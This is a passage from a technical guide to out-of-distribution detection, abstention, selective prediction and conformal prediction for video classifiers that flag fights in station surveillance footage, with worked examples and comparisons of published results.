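These logits only illustrate the arithmetic, and real scores overlap. A fight that is distant or half hidden by a pillar may well have a higher energy than the hug. If the 95% rule puts the threshold at −3.0, the hug passes as familiar. Energy also has the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. If the hug's logits double, as in the earlier example, its energy falls to −6.40 and it counts as more familiar than the real fight.

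### Distances from the training clips

A developer can also store each training clip's features from the layer just before the logits and measure how far a new clip's features are from them.

Rashidi's audit used the Mahalanobis distance from a single average of all normal frames. With a classifier, developers usually compute an average μ_c for each class c and take the distance to the nearest one:

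D² = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the new clip's features and Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training clips hardly vary. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 1, a clip four units from the average has a distance of 1 if it deviates along the first feature and 4 if it deviates along the second.

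The score therefore depends on a clean training set. Suppose ten of 1,000 training clips come from a shaking camera and lie 30 units from the mean on the second feature, five on each side. They raise that feature's standard deviation from 1 to about 3.2, and the distance of the clip four units away drops from 4 to about 1.3. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* and propose reducing the covariance in the direction of each new input's features, so that deviations in that direction count for more. They adjust only the directions in which the training features vary least, to preserve the main structure of the familiar data. The correction beat earlier methods in most of their tests, but those tests used photographs, not video.

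The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms one cluster around its average. Suppose half the training fights happen standing and half on the ground, and one feature is close to −5 for standing fights and +5 for ground fights. The average is 0, but no training fight has a value near 0. A new clip at 0 has a distance of 0, while a typical training fight has a distance of about 1, so the score ranks the unfamiliar clip as more familiar than any of the training fights.

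Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by measuring the gap to individual training clips:

d_k = ‖f − f_(k)‖

where f_(k) is the k-th closest training clip. The clip at 0 is about five units from its nearest neighbour and so scores high. Using, say, the fifth-closest clip instead of the closest prevents one odd training clip from making everything near it look familiar. The system has to keep the features of every training clip. For 100,000 clips with 2,000 features each, that takes about 800 megabytes.

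### Ensembles and outlier examples

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can also serve as an OOD score. To measure it, developers use entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all classes are equally likely:

disagreement = H(average of the networks' answers) − average of H(each answer)

Suppose three networks each give 90% probability to one of three classes, "walk", "fight" or "fall", and split the rest evenly between the other two. If all three favour "fight", their disagreement is zero. If each favours a different class, their average prediction is a third for each class, and the disagreement is the entropy of that average minus the entropy of each network's prediction, or 1.10 − 0.39 ≈ 0.70. But networks trained on the same clips can make the same mistake, and if all three classify a hug as a fight, their disagreement is also zero.

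Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times, each time with a different random part switched off. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021) tested it on video in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, using ten runs per clip on four kinds of network and two sets of unfamiliar actions. Its AUROC was lower than that of plain softmax in all eight comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.044. They did not test an ensemble of separately trained networks, which might have done better.

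Developers can also train the classifier with outlier examples, meaning clips that belong to none of its classes. For these clips the training adds a second loss, which is lowest when the network spreads its confidence evenly over the K classes:

L_out = −(1/K) Σ ln p_k

For the hug, whose confidences are 4.6%, 92.8% and 2.5%, this loss is 2.27. The loss is lowest, at ln 3 or 1.10, when all three confidences are equal, so training would push them closer together. Outliers that resemble what the camera will film are hard to find. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, real but unusual footage helped and random noise did not.

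What a buyer must ask the vendor for depends on the score, since many products give only a label and a confidence.

| Method | What it needs besides the classifier | Extra work for each live clip |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Nothing | Almost none |
| Energy | Access to the logits | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Averages and covariance of the training features | A few matrix multiplications |
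| Nearest-neighbour distance | Stored features of the training clips | A comparison with each stored clip, or a search index |
| Ensemble | Several separately trained networks | A full run of each extra network |
| Outlier examples | Varied clips from outside the classes, and retraining | None, apart from the score used with it |

Among methods that use only one network, computing time is rarely a good reason to prefer one score over another. In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) timed an entire experiment on one graphics card. It took 920 seconds with a score based on the classifier's probabilities and 947 seconds with the Mahalanobis distance. The difference was only about 3% because running the network took most of the time.

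### The scores compared on action videos

*MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores on five collections of action videos with more than 85,000 clips in total. For the near-OOD tests, they split one collection's actions into two groups, trained on the first and used the second as unfamiliar behaviour. In the far-OOD tests, the unfamiliar clips come from a different collection, so the style of the footage changes as well as the behaviour.

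The table gives their near-OOD results for a classifier that uses the picture and the movement between frames. Each cell shows AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Score | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-600 | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.957 (22%) | 0.877 (45%) | 0.762 (64%) | 0.676 (76%) |
| Energy | 0.961 (23%) | 0.875 (43%) | 0.755 (69%) | 0.683 (77%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 (12%) | 0.853 (40%) | 0.358 (94%) | 0.430 (99%) |
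| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.969 (16%) | 0.885 (43%) | 0.746 (69%) | 0.636 (76%) |

Energy was no better overall than maximum softmax probability, so the advantage in the fight and hug example didn't carry over to these collections. The Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 on UCF101 and HMDB51, but it also had the worst AUROC on HMDB51, so a buyer should ask for both measures. On the other two collections, it was worse than guessing.

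The choice of collection mattered more than the choice of score. The classifier got 99% of familiar clips right on UCF101, 89% on HMDB51, 80% on Kinetics-600 and 71% on EPIC-Kitchens, and the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell in the same order. A network that confuses the behaviours it has learned will plausibly also be poor at separating them from new ones, though four collections are too few to establish a rule. The high AUROCs on UCF101 may be partly due to its revealing backgrounds, since a new action there often comes with a new place and a score can respond to the place alone.

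### Evidential learning and open-set action recognition

An open-set action recognition system must name the behaviours it has learned and reject all others. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of action recognition, calls this a key component of any system for an open world. It also notes that one paper it covers uses "open-set" more loosely, so a vendor who uses the term should explain what the product rejects.

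Bao and colleagues built an early system of this kind for video, called DEAR. Instead of probabilities, the network produces an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more. The system adds one to each amount, and the total is S. With K classes, the probability of class k and the overall uncertainty u are

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S and u = K / S

Suppose a clip of a fight yields evidence of 1 for "walk", 12 for "fight" and 1 for "fall". Then S = 2 + 13 + 2 = 17, the probability of a fight is 13/17, or 76%, and the uncertainty is 3/17, or 0.18. A clip of a hug might yield evidence of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1. S is 4.8, the probability of a fight is 52% and the uncertainty is 3/4.8, or 0.63. "Fight" is still the leading class, but an uncertainty threshold of 0.5 would reject the clip. With no evidence, S is 3 and the uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1.

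The uncertainty measures a lack of evidence and doesn't rise when the evidence conflicts. Evidence of 12 each for "walk" and "fight" and none for "fall" gives S = 27 and an uncertainty of only 0.11, although the classifier gives "walk" and "fight" equal probability.

The formula also doesn't ensure that a hug produces little evidence. The basic training loss is ln S − ln(e_y + 1), where y is the correct class. As with softmax, if no training clip shows a hug, the loss doesn't teach the network how to respond to one. Bao and colleagues therefore added a second loss that rewards low uncertainty on correct answers and high uncertainty on wrong ones. They also trained two helper branches, one on clips with shuffled frames and one that processes frames as still pictures. Training pushes the main network's features to be independent of the features from these branches, so that the network relies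 more on movement and less on the background.

DEAR was trained on UCF101 and tested with two other collections, HMDB51 and MiT-v2, as the unfamiliar actions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.771 to 0.870 across four kinds of network. It beat plain softmax on all four, by less than 0.02 on three of them and by the most, from 0.829 to 0.870, on the other. Accuracy on familiar actions hardly changed with DEAR, but an older method called OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the output, cut it from 94% to 57% with one of the networks. A vendor who adds a way to reject unfamiliar clips should therefore report how well the product still recognises familiar ones.

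The experiment had two flaws that affect these figures. Bao and colleagues thought only a few actions appeared in more than one collection, and didn't remove them. When Dong and colleagues prepared the same two collections for their own tests, they removed 31 of UCF101's 101 classes for overlapping with HMDB51. In the DEAR test, a correct answer for such an action could count as a mistake, and a method could score higher by responding to the style of the footage. Bao and colleagues also set their threshold so that 95% of the training clips passed. A network usually fits its training clips better than new ones, so at that threshold it would probably reject more than 5% of new clips of familiar actions.

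DEAR's mistakes resemble the background errors described earlier. Of the actions it was not trained on, it most often mistook "shoot ball" for a known one, usually "archery". Bao and colleagues attribute this to the large areas of grass in videos of both actions. On ten actions that performers mimed out of context, the helper branches raised accuracy from 27% to 34%.

DEAR also assumes that a clip contains one action. On a station platform, several people do different things, and one person may be walking and shouting at once. *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning* (2023) introduces MULE, which estimates each action separately, so strong evidence for "walking" need not count against "shouting". With a single action, MULE reduces to DEAR. MULE suits surveillance better in principle, but a vendor would still have to test it on station footage.

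### Comparing picture, motion and sound

A system can compare several sources of information within a video. One is optical flow, which records how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Software can compute it from ordinary footage, so the system can compare picture and motion even if the camera has no microphone.

Dong and colleagues trained one classifier on the picture and another on the flow. The two usually agree on a familiar clip. On an unfamiliar one, each can use only the features it has already learned, and they are more likely to choose different classes. Suppose the clip shows a hug, which neither was trained to recognise. The picture classifier might give 5% walk, 90% fight and 5% fall, while the flow classifier gives 70%, 20% and 10%. The three differences add up to 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 1.40, out of a possible 2. On HMDB51, this total averaged 0.63 for familiar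 clips and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones.

To widen the gap, Dong and colleagues trained the two classifiers to agree on the correct class but disagree about how to divide the remaining confidence. This method, called Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), reduced the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability from 22% to 7% on UCF101. On Kinetics-600, which has far more classes, it fell only from 64% to 63%. They also made artificial outliers by blending the features of clips from two similar classes, which avoids the need to collect real ones.

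Li, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *DPU*, argue that A2D does harm by demanding equal disagreement for every clip. A typical fight sits near the centre of its class, where picture and flow should agree, and forcing them apart there confuses the classifier. Their method, dynamic prototype updating, keeps a running average of each class's features, called a prototype, and changes it more slowly when the clips in a training batch vary a lot. It then multiplies the pressure to disagree by

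1 − sigmoid(F · P)

where F is the clip's features, P is the prototype and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If the product F · P is 3, the weight is 0.05, and if it is 0, the weight is 0.5. A typical clip therefore gets about a tenth of the pressure of an unusual one.

Doorenbos and colleagues noticed that both methods compare picture and flow during training but go back to ordinary scores, such as energy, once the system is running. Their detector makes the comparison at run time. It uses a network with three outputs: logits from the picture, logits from the flow, and joint logits from both. For each class, they use familiar clips to fit a straight-line formula that predicts the joint logit from the other two:

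predicted joint logit = w_1 × picture logit + w_2 × flow logit + w_0

On familiar HMDB51 clips, the predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.998. This relationship tends not to hold for unfamiliar clips. Suppose a clip of a hug has picture logits of 0, 4 and 0 and flow logits of 3, 1 and 0, both weights are 0.6, and w_0 is zero. The predicted joint logits are 1.8, 3.0 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 22%, 74% and 4%. If the network's actual joint probabilities are 5%, 93% and 3%, the straight-line distance between the two sets is 0.26, compared with nearly zero for a typical familiar clip.

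The detector adds a Mahalanobis distance, calculated only in the directions where familiar features vary least. It rescales both numbers to the range of the logits, which gives s′ and r′, and combines them with the classifier's own output:

g = (e^(s′) + e^(r′)) / (Σ e^(z_k) + e^(s′) + e^(r′))

This gives softmax the "none of these" option it normally lacks. If s′ is 1 and r′ is 3 for the hug, g is 22.8/49.2, or 46%. If s′ is 0.5 and r′ is 1 for the fight, g is 7%.

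Doorenbos and colleagues retrained the two earlier methods three times each and compared all three methods on near-OOD tests. The table gives the average FPR95. For the earlier methods, it uses the best score based on the classifier's output.

| Method | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-600 | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | 8.0% | 38.4% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| Dynamic prototype updating | 10.0% | 35.9% | 63.4% | 70.7% |
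| Modality-aware detector | 6.5% | 33.8% | 63.0% | 69.0% |

The new detector has the lowest average, but its lead is small, and several of these figures vary between training runs with a standard deviation of three to five points. On the two harder collections, all three methods missed more than 60% of unfamiliar clips. Dynamic prototype updating is no better than A2D overall. Its advantage, like most of the new detector's, appears in the far-OOD tests. With Kinetics-600 as the familiar collection, the best average FPR95 was 50.2% for A2D, 45.9% for dynamic prototype updating and 39.7% for the new detector.

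A single published figure can be unreliable. Li, Gong and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 7.2% on one far-OOD test, but the three new runs averaged 19.3%. On another, the published figure was 36.4% and the new runs averaged 27.2%. The published and new averages over all four tests with that familiar collection almost match, so the new runs don't suggest that the published figures were generally exaggerated, but a buyer who saw only one test could have been badly misled. The best ordinary score also varied with the test and the training method. It was energy in some cases and nearest-neighbour distance or Mahalanobis distance in others.

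Adding sound helped a little where it was available. With familiar clips from EPIC-Kitchens and unfamiliar ones from Kinetics-600, it lowered the new detector's FPR95 from 12.8% with video and optical flow to 10.8%. With sound alone, the FPR95 was 48.5%. But in the near-OOD test with all three sources, the detector's AUROC was only 0.655, compared with 0.733 for A2D with a simpler score.

Doorenbos and colleagues also show individual failures. All the methods they illustrate accepted a clip of sword fighting in a gym as familiar. They suggest that the gym resembled the setting of dribbling a ball, which was a familiar action, as was drawing a sword. Conversely, the methods rated an odd but genuine clip of someone pouring as mostly unfamiliar.

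### New actions in continuous footage

All these tests use clips already cut to contain one action. But a camera records continuously, and an unfamiliar action may last two seconds between familiar ones. *Towards Open-World Human Action Segmentation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Xing, Boey and Cheng, 2025) instead labels every frame of a continuous recording, using body or hand joints and the positions of objects. If the largest logit for a frame is below a threshold, the system treats the action as new. It then groups the new frames so that a person could later name each group.

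Two changes to training are meant to make new actions stand out. One blends pairs of movement sequences, along with their labels, to imitate actions that lie between two known ones. The other pulls the features of each known action closer together and pushes the class averages apart. The AUROC was 0.53 with blending alone, 0.72 with clustering alone, and 0.85 with both.

That result comes from a test on one of the six people in Bimacs, which contains just over two hours of kitchen and workshop tasks. On H2O, which shows four people handling objects, the AUROC was 0.73. Most of the competing networks scored exactly 0.500. Scores that vary between frames rarely produce exactly that value, so these networks may have given every frame the same score, which would make them a weak comparison. On H2O, the new method was also slightly worse than its predecessor at finding where actions start and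 end, under the strictest of the three criteria. The grouping step is a further problem on a platform, because the usual method requires the number of groups to be set in advance, and nobody knows how many new kinds of behaviour will appear next month.

### Choosing a score for a fixed camera

None of these action collections is surveillance footage. UCF101 has many sports clips, HMDB51 and Kinetics-600 contain mostly everyday and sporting actions, and EPIC-Kitchens shows cooking from the cook's point of view. People usually appear large in these videos. In surveillance footage of a platform, they may be only 30 pixels tall and block one another from view, and the unfamiliar behaviour that matters is rare.

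The near-OOD results are the better guide for a camera already in place, because its familiar and unfamiliar clips share the same background and lens. The far-OOD results look better partly because the score can also detect the change of footage. That sensitivity can cause false alarms in a station, where a score that reacts to wet paving will flag an ordinary walk on the first rainy evening.

In Rashidi's audit, nearest-neighbour detectors built on other datasets had an average AUROC of only 0.424 on ShanghaiTech, so operators should measure distances against footage from the camera in question. Tamang and colleagues write in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that nobody has yet definitively established the best way to detect shifts in complex real-world data.

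Energy is a sensible score to start with because it needs only the logits, adds almost no computing and stayed above chance in all four of Dong's tests. Maximum softmax probability did about as well and is an alternative if the vendor gives access only to confidences. The vendor can then try nearest-neighbour distance on the same clips and adopt it if it clearly does better. Mahalanobis distance should pass the same test before anyone relies on it, because it was the best score on one collection and worse than guessing on another. An ensemble or a modality-aware detector is worth the extra work only if it outperforms these scores on the operator's own footage.

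The test needs three sets of clips from the site's cameras, none used in training: ordinary familiar behaviour, staged fights, and harmless behaviour that the classifier hasn't learned, such as hugs, dancing and people struggling with pushchairs. For each score, the tester sets the threshold using half of the familiar clips and half of the fights. The other halves show whether about 95% of each pass, and the unfamiliar clips give the FPR95. With 200 unfamiliar clips, an FPR95 of 45% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a lead of two or three points doesn't justify choosing a more complicated score.

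Once the system is running, the share of clips it flags as unfamiliar is also useful. If the threshold passes 95% of familiar clips and the flagged share rises from 5% to 15% in a day, something about the scene has probably changed, such as the weather, the lighting or the camera angle, and someone has to look at the flagged clips to find out what. A steady 5% is less informative, because the system may still be labelling clips wrongly.

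## Deciding when the system should give no answer

Two pupils on a platform grab each other's jackets and stagger about. They may be fighting or playing, and for several seconds the footage would look the same either way. If the classifier was trained on many real fights, the clip gets the label "fight" and a low out-of-distribution (OOD) score. The label may still be wrong, and no measure of unfamiliarity will detect the error.

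A system abstains when it gives no classification and passes the case on. It can have reason to abstain because a clip is novel, like one of a man struggling with a mattress, or because it is ambiguous, like the scuffle, which resembles the training footage but could be either playing or fighting. More training footage can help with novel clips, but it can't resolve the ambiguity if playing and fighting produce the same movements. Watching for longer, using a microphone or sending a guard over might resolve it.

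A measure of one kind of uncertainty can miss the other completely. Suppose three networks each give the scuffle 50% "fight" and 50% "play". Neither label is favoured, but the three outputs are identical, so the ensemble disagreement score from the previous section is zero. An auditor who looked only at that score would think the clip was easy to classify.

### Unfamiliar clips and wrong labels

A label can be right or wrong whether or not the clip is familiar. In all four of these examples, the classifier answers "fight".

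| Clip | Familiar? | Label right? | Result of abstaining when the OOD score is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punch-up in daylight | Yes | Yes | Staff get a correct alert |
| Playful scuffle | Yes | No | Staff get a false alert |
| Fight in which a man swings a crutch | No | Yes | The system withholds a correct alert |
| Passer-by giving chest compressions | No | No | The system withholds a false alert |

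Even a perfect OOD score therefore lets the scuffle through, because the movements are familiar and only their meaning differs.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should aim to catch wrong labels instead of unfamiliar inputs. To compare these aims, they used the known origin of each photograph to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, then counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. In most of their 18 tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier had made those errors on familiar photographs.

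Covariate shift was harder to handle. One network classified 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 55.2% after the researchers made them much brighter. With 1,000 photographs of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the ordinary ones and 448 on the bright ones. A detector that rejected every bright photograph would remove 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, but it would also discard 552 correct answers. With a milder change in brightness, the network still got 80.4% right, and it isn't obvious whether those photographs should count as out-of-distribution.

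Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that those best at detecting unfamiliar photographs were not always best at catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several later studies with the same general result. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes a better target, which is to accept correct answers even under covariate shift and reject wrong ones whatever their cause. On the platform, that would mean accepting the system's answer for the fight with the crutch and rejecting its answers for the scuffle and the chest compressions.

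An auditor can test for this by marking each of the classifier's answers on the site's own clips as right or wrong, then counting how many of the wrong ones the system withholds. Guérin and colleagues also found that fitting the detector only on training examples that the classifier gets right raised one detector's average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision unchanged at 0.68.

### Can OOD detection work at all?

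A more fundamental objection is that OOD scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that softmax and energy scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to give, while distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are. Both kinds of score can be wrong because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart.

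In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks correctly classified 95% of new photographs from those classes. When it was tested on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the network had never needed features that distinguish a dog from a cat. The classifier that labelled a hug as a fight also lacked the features needed to tell the two apart.

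Li and colleagues also found that ambiguity is hard to tell from novelty. A photograph of several objects is ambiguous for a classifier that must choose one label, even when every object is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ones of unfamiliar objects, scores from the classifier's output separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.6. So when a system has low confidence about a platform clip, staff have little indication of whether the clip is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

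Training on outlier examples, one of the remedies in the previous section, improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. A vendor who uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as dancing or mattresses, should check that the product still recognises familiar behaviour in changed conditions, such as a fight in the rain.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examine whether any algorithm could do better. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar data gets as close as desired to the best possible detector as the training data grow. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that this is impossible in several settings, including the most general one, where familiar and unfamiliar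 data may overlap.

An invented example shows why overlap between familiar and unfamiliar footage matters. Two stations have identical familiar footage, 10% of which shows people grappling, and half of all new clips at each station are unfamiliar. At the first station, the unfamiliar clips show play-fighting, which looks like the grappling. At the second, they show dancing, which looks like nothing in the training footage. A detector at the first station should flag anything that looks like grappling as unfamiliar, because it would then be wrong on 5% of all clips (the familiar grappling) instead of 50% (the play-fighting). At the second station, the same rule would only add errors on 5% of clips. The training footage is the same at both stations, so more of it can't help an algorithm choose between the two rules.

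Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory and showed that some problems remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting. They also found practical conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

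Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the impossibility results too pessimistic. They use a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of training examples needed vary from case to case. Under this definition, detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones. An algorithm can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest, which is a nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold. With enough examples, the accepted region covers almost everything familiar. Detection may still not be learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs merely don't overlap, because the gap between them could be too small for any given set of examples to reveal.

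Defenders of OOD detection can also argue that some of its reported failures are mistakes in the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, on a collection of scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the training set contained them. When he removed the memos from the training set and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A vendor could make the same mistake by treating hugs as unfamiliar in a test when the training clips labelled "no fight" include hugs.

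Correcting the test solved only part of the problem. In 19 corrected settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector trained only on familiar data matched it, because that training gave the detectors no way to identify which information in the measurements was relevant.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled examples of unfamiliar data tend to do better, provided the labels are accurate and the coverage is good. Good coverage is difficult to achieve. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to its familiar classes. This supports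 the earlier warning about adding an "other" class to a fight detector.

Fixed cameras are a hard case because the unfamiliar inputs they capture are mostly near-OOD, meaning new classes from the same visual domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested detectors on eight collections that each cover a single visual domain. At the usual 95% threshold, one detector missed only 1.09% of unfamiliar images from other domains but 81.21% of new classes from the same domain. The paper calls near-OOD detection in this setting "largely unsolved". A more accurate classifier won't necessarily help, because *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that higher accuracy does not generally go with better OOD detection.

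The critics are right that an OOD score can't guarantee that a label is correct. It can still be useful for inputs that lie far from the training footage, such as a fogged lens, a camera knocked sideways or a samba band, but the scuffle needs a different safeguard.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of clips it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 clips from a station, a risk of 10% at full coverage. If 60 of those errors are among the 200 clips it is least confident about, abstaining on those clips leaves 40 errors in 800, so risk falls to 5% at 80% coverage.

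Only 60 of the 200 withheld answers were wrong, so the system also withheld 140 correct ones. Abstaining on 200 clips at random would have left about 80 errors in 800, the same 10% error rate as before, so the gain depends entirely on how well confidence ranks the clips. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. With a good ranking, risk keeps falling as the system answers less.

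Now suppose the operator installs the same system at a station beside a school. Of 1,000 clips there, 800 are like those at the old station, and 200 show pupils play-fighting. The classifier labels every play-fight "fight" with over 90% confidence.

| Abstain below | Old station: answers | Wrong | Risk | School station: answers | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |
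| 60% confidence | 800 | 40 | 5% | 840 | 232 | 27.6% |
| 80% confidence | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 680 | 212 | 31.2% |

At the school station, the system's answers are less accurate with a strict threshold than with none. The threshold removes hundreds of uncertain clips, most of which the classifier had labelled correctly, and keeps all 200 confident errors. The system also abstains less often than at the old station, so a manager who monitors only the abstention rate would think it was performing better.

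An OOD threshold could catch confident errors caused by low sun or a new camera angle, so a system should abstain if either its confidence is too low or the OOD score is too high. The threshold wouldn't catch the errors on play-fights, because play-fights look familiar to the system. Only labelled clips from the school station would reveal those errors.

Overall risk can also be low even when the software makes the errors that matter most. If 20 of 10,000 clips from a platform show fights, software that always answers "no fight" has a risk of 0.2% at full coverage but misses every fight. The vendor should therefore supply one curve for missed fights and another for false alarms.

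### Conformal prediction

A system can list every label that remains plausible instead of abstaining completely. "Hug or fight" is more useful to a guard than no answer. Conformal prediction builds such lists and guarantees that they contain the correct label at a chosen minimum rate, provided that new footage comes from the same distribution as the footage used for calibration.

Suppose the developer adds hugs to the training clips, so that the classes are walk, fight, fall and hug. The developer also keeps back 999 labelled clips and gives each one a score:

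s = 1 − confidence in the correct label

Each clip's score is 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a fight recognised with 93% confidence scores 0.07, and a hug labelled "hug" with only 20% confidence scores 0.80. If the system's list of possible labels is to contain the correct one 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores of n clips from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up if necessary. With 999 clips, this is the 900th-lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the system lists every label with at least 30% confidence.

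A system can list every label to which the classifier gives at least 30%. For a new clip, the classifier might give 48% to "fight", 44% to "hug", 5% to "walk" and 3% to "fall", so the system answers "fight or hug". If one label gets 93%, the system lists only that label. If no label reaches 30%, the list is empty and the system abstains.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new clip's score for its correct label among the scores of the 999 held-out clips. If the new clip comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, apart from ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the correct label is on the list. The required condition, called exchangeability, is that the order in which the clips arrive carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier produces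 long lists.

The 90% is an average over all clips, so it may not hold for fights. If two clips in 1,000 show a fight, the lists could omit "fight" for both and still be right for 99.8% of clips. The developer can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each class, using held-out clips of fights to set the one for "fight". If only staged fights are available, the guarantee does not extend to real ones.

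The 90% also doesn't apply separately to the lists with just one label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lists contain two labels and always include the correct one, while the other 900 contain one label. All 100 permitted errors could then be among the 900 single-label lists, giving those lists an error rate of 11%. Operators should know this before they treat a single label as 90% certain.

A new camera breaks exchangeability. If its footage is blurrier, the correct label may get less than 30% confidence in a quarter of clips, and the lists would then contain it only 75% of the time. Nothing on the screen would change except perhaps the number of long or empty lists. Behaviour outside the four classes is a worse problem, because no list can contain its correct label.

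Weighted conformal prediction can repair the guarantee under covariate shift. It gives each held-out clip a weight, according to how common such clips are at the new camera compared with the old one:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 80% of the held-out clips were recorded in daytime and 20% at night, but the new camera's footage is split evenly between the two. Each daytime clip gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each night clip 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 5% of daytime scores and 30% of night scores exceed the old threshold of 0.70, that threshold misses the correct label in 10% of clips at the old camera but 17.5% at the new one. The weighted calculation raises the threshold until the weighted share of misses is back to 10%, with a small allowance for the new clip itself, so more answers will contain two labels.

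The weights have to be correct, and developers usually estimate them from unlabelled footage, which weakens the guarantee. If the old footage contains no night clips, weighting cannot make up for their absence. The method also assumes that the same footage would still have the same correct label. That assumption fails at the school station, where grappling is usually play, so the method would give false assurance there.

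Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the scene changes. It starts with a permitted miss rate α of, say, 10% and adjusts it after every clip whose correct label becomes known:

α_next = α + 0.01 × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the list omitted the correct label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later lists longer, and a list that includes the correct label raises it by 0.001. Over 10,000 labelled clips, the share of misses must lie within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, however the footage changes. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a related robotics technique, FAIL-Detect, which needs no examples of failure and compares warning signals with conformal thresholds that vary over time.

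The adaptive guarantee applies over the long run, so it can hold even if the system misses all night, as long as enough correct lists follow. It also requires someone to supply the correct labels. If staff check only the alerts, an attack that the system labelled "walk" never counts as a miss, and the lists may get shorter when they should get longer. The operator can instead have someone label a random sample of all clips and adjust α using only those. At 100 clips a day, labelling 10,000 would take more than three months.

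### What happens after an abstention

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that many products can't safely stop when an input is unfamiliar. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway can't pause its perception. A surveillance system can stop classifying without causing a crash, but a fight on a station platform will continue whether or not the software classifies it.

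Every abstention therefore needs a follow-up step. If the clip is ambiguous, the system can examine the next few seconds and try again, up to a fixed limit. If the clip is unfamiliar, or still ambiguous at the limit, a person should review it, with a message such as "Unclear: hug or fight" or "Unfamiliar scene". Simple rules, such as an alert for a person on the tracks, should keep running throughout. The system must never record an abstention as "no fight", which happens by default if the software sends only positive alerts.

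Abstentions also take up staff time. If the system abstains on 6% of 10,000 clips a day and each takes half a minute to watch, reviewing them takes five hours a day. An operator with only one hour of staff time available must lower the abstention rate or hire someone, because any events in unwatched clips will be missed. In the "black screen" mode described in the first section, nobody would otherwise be looking at that camera.

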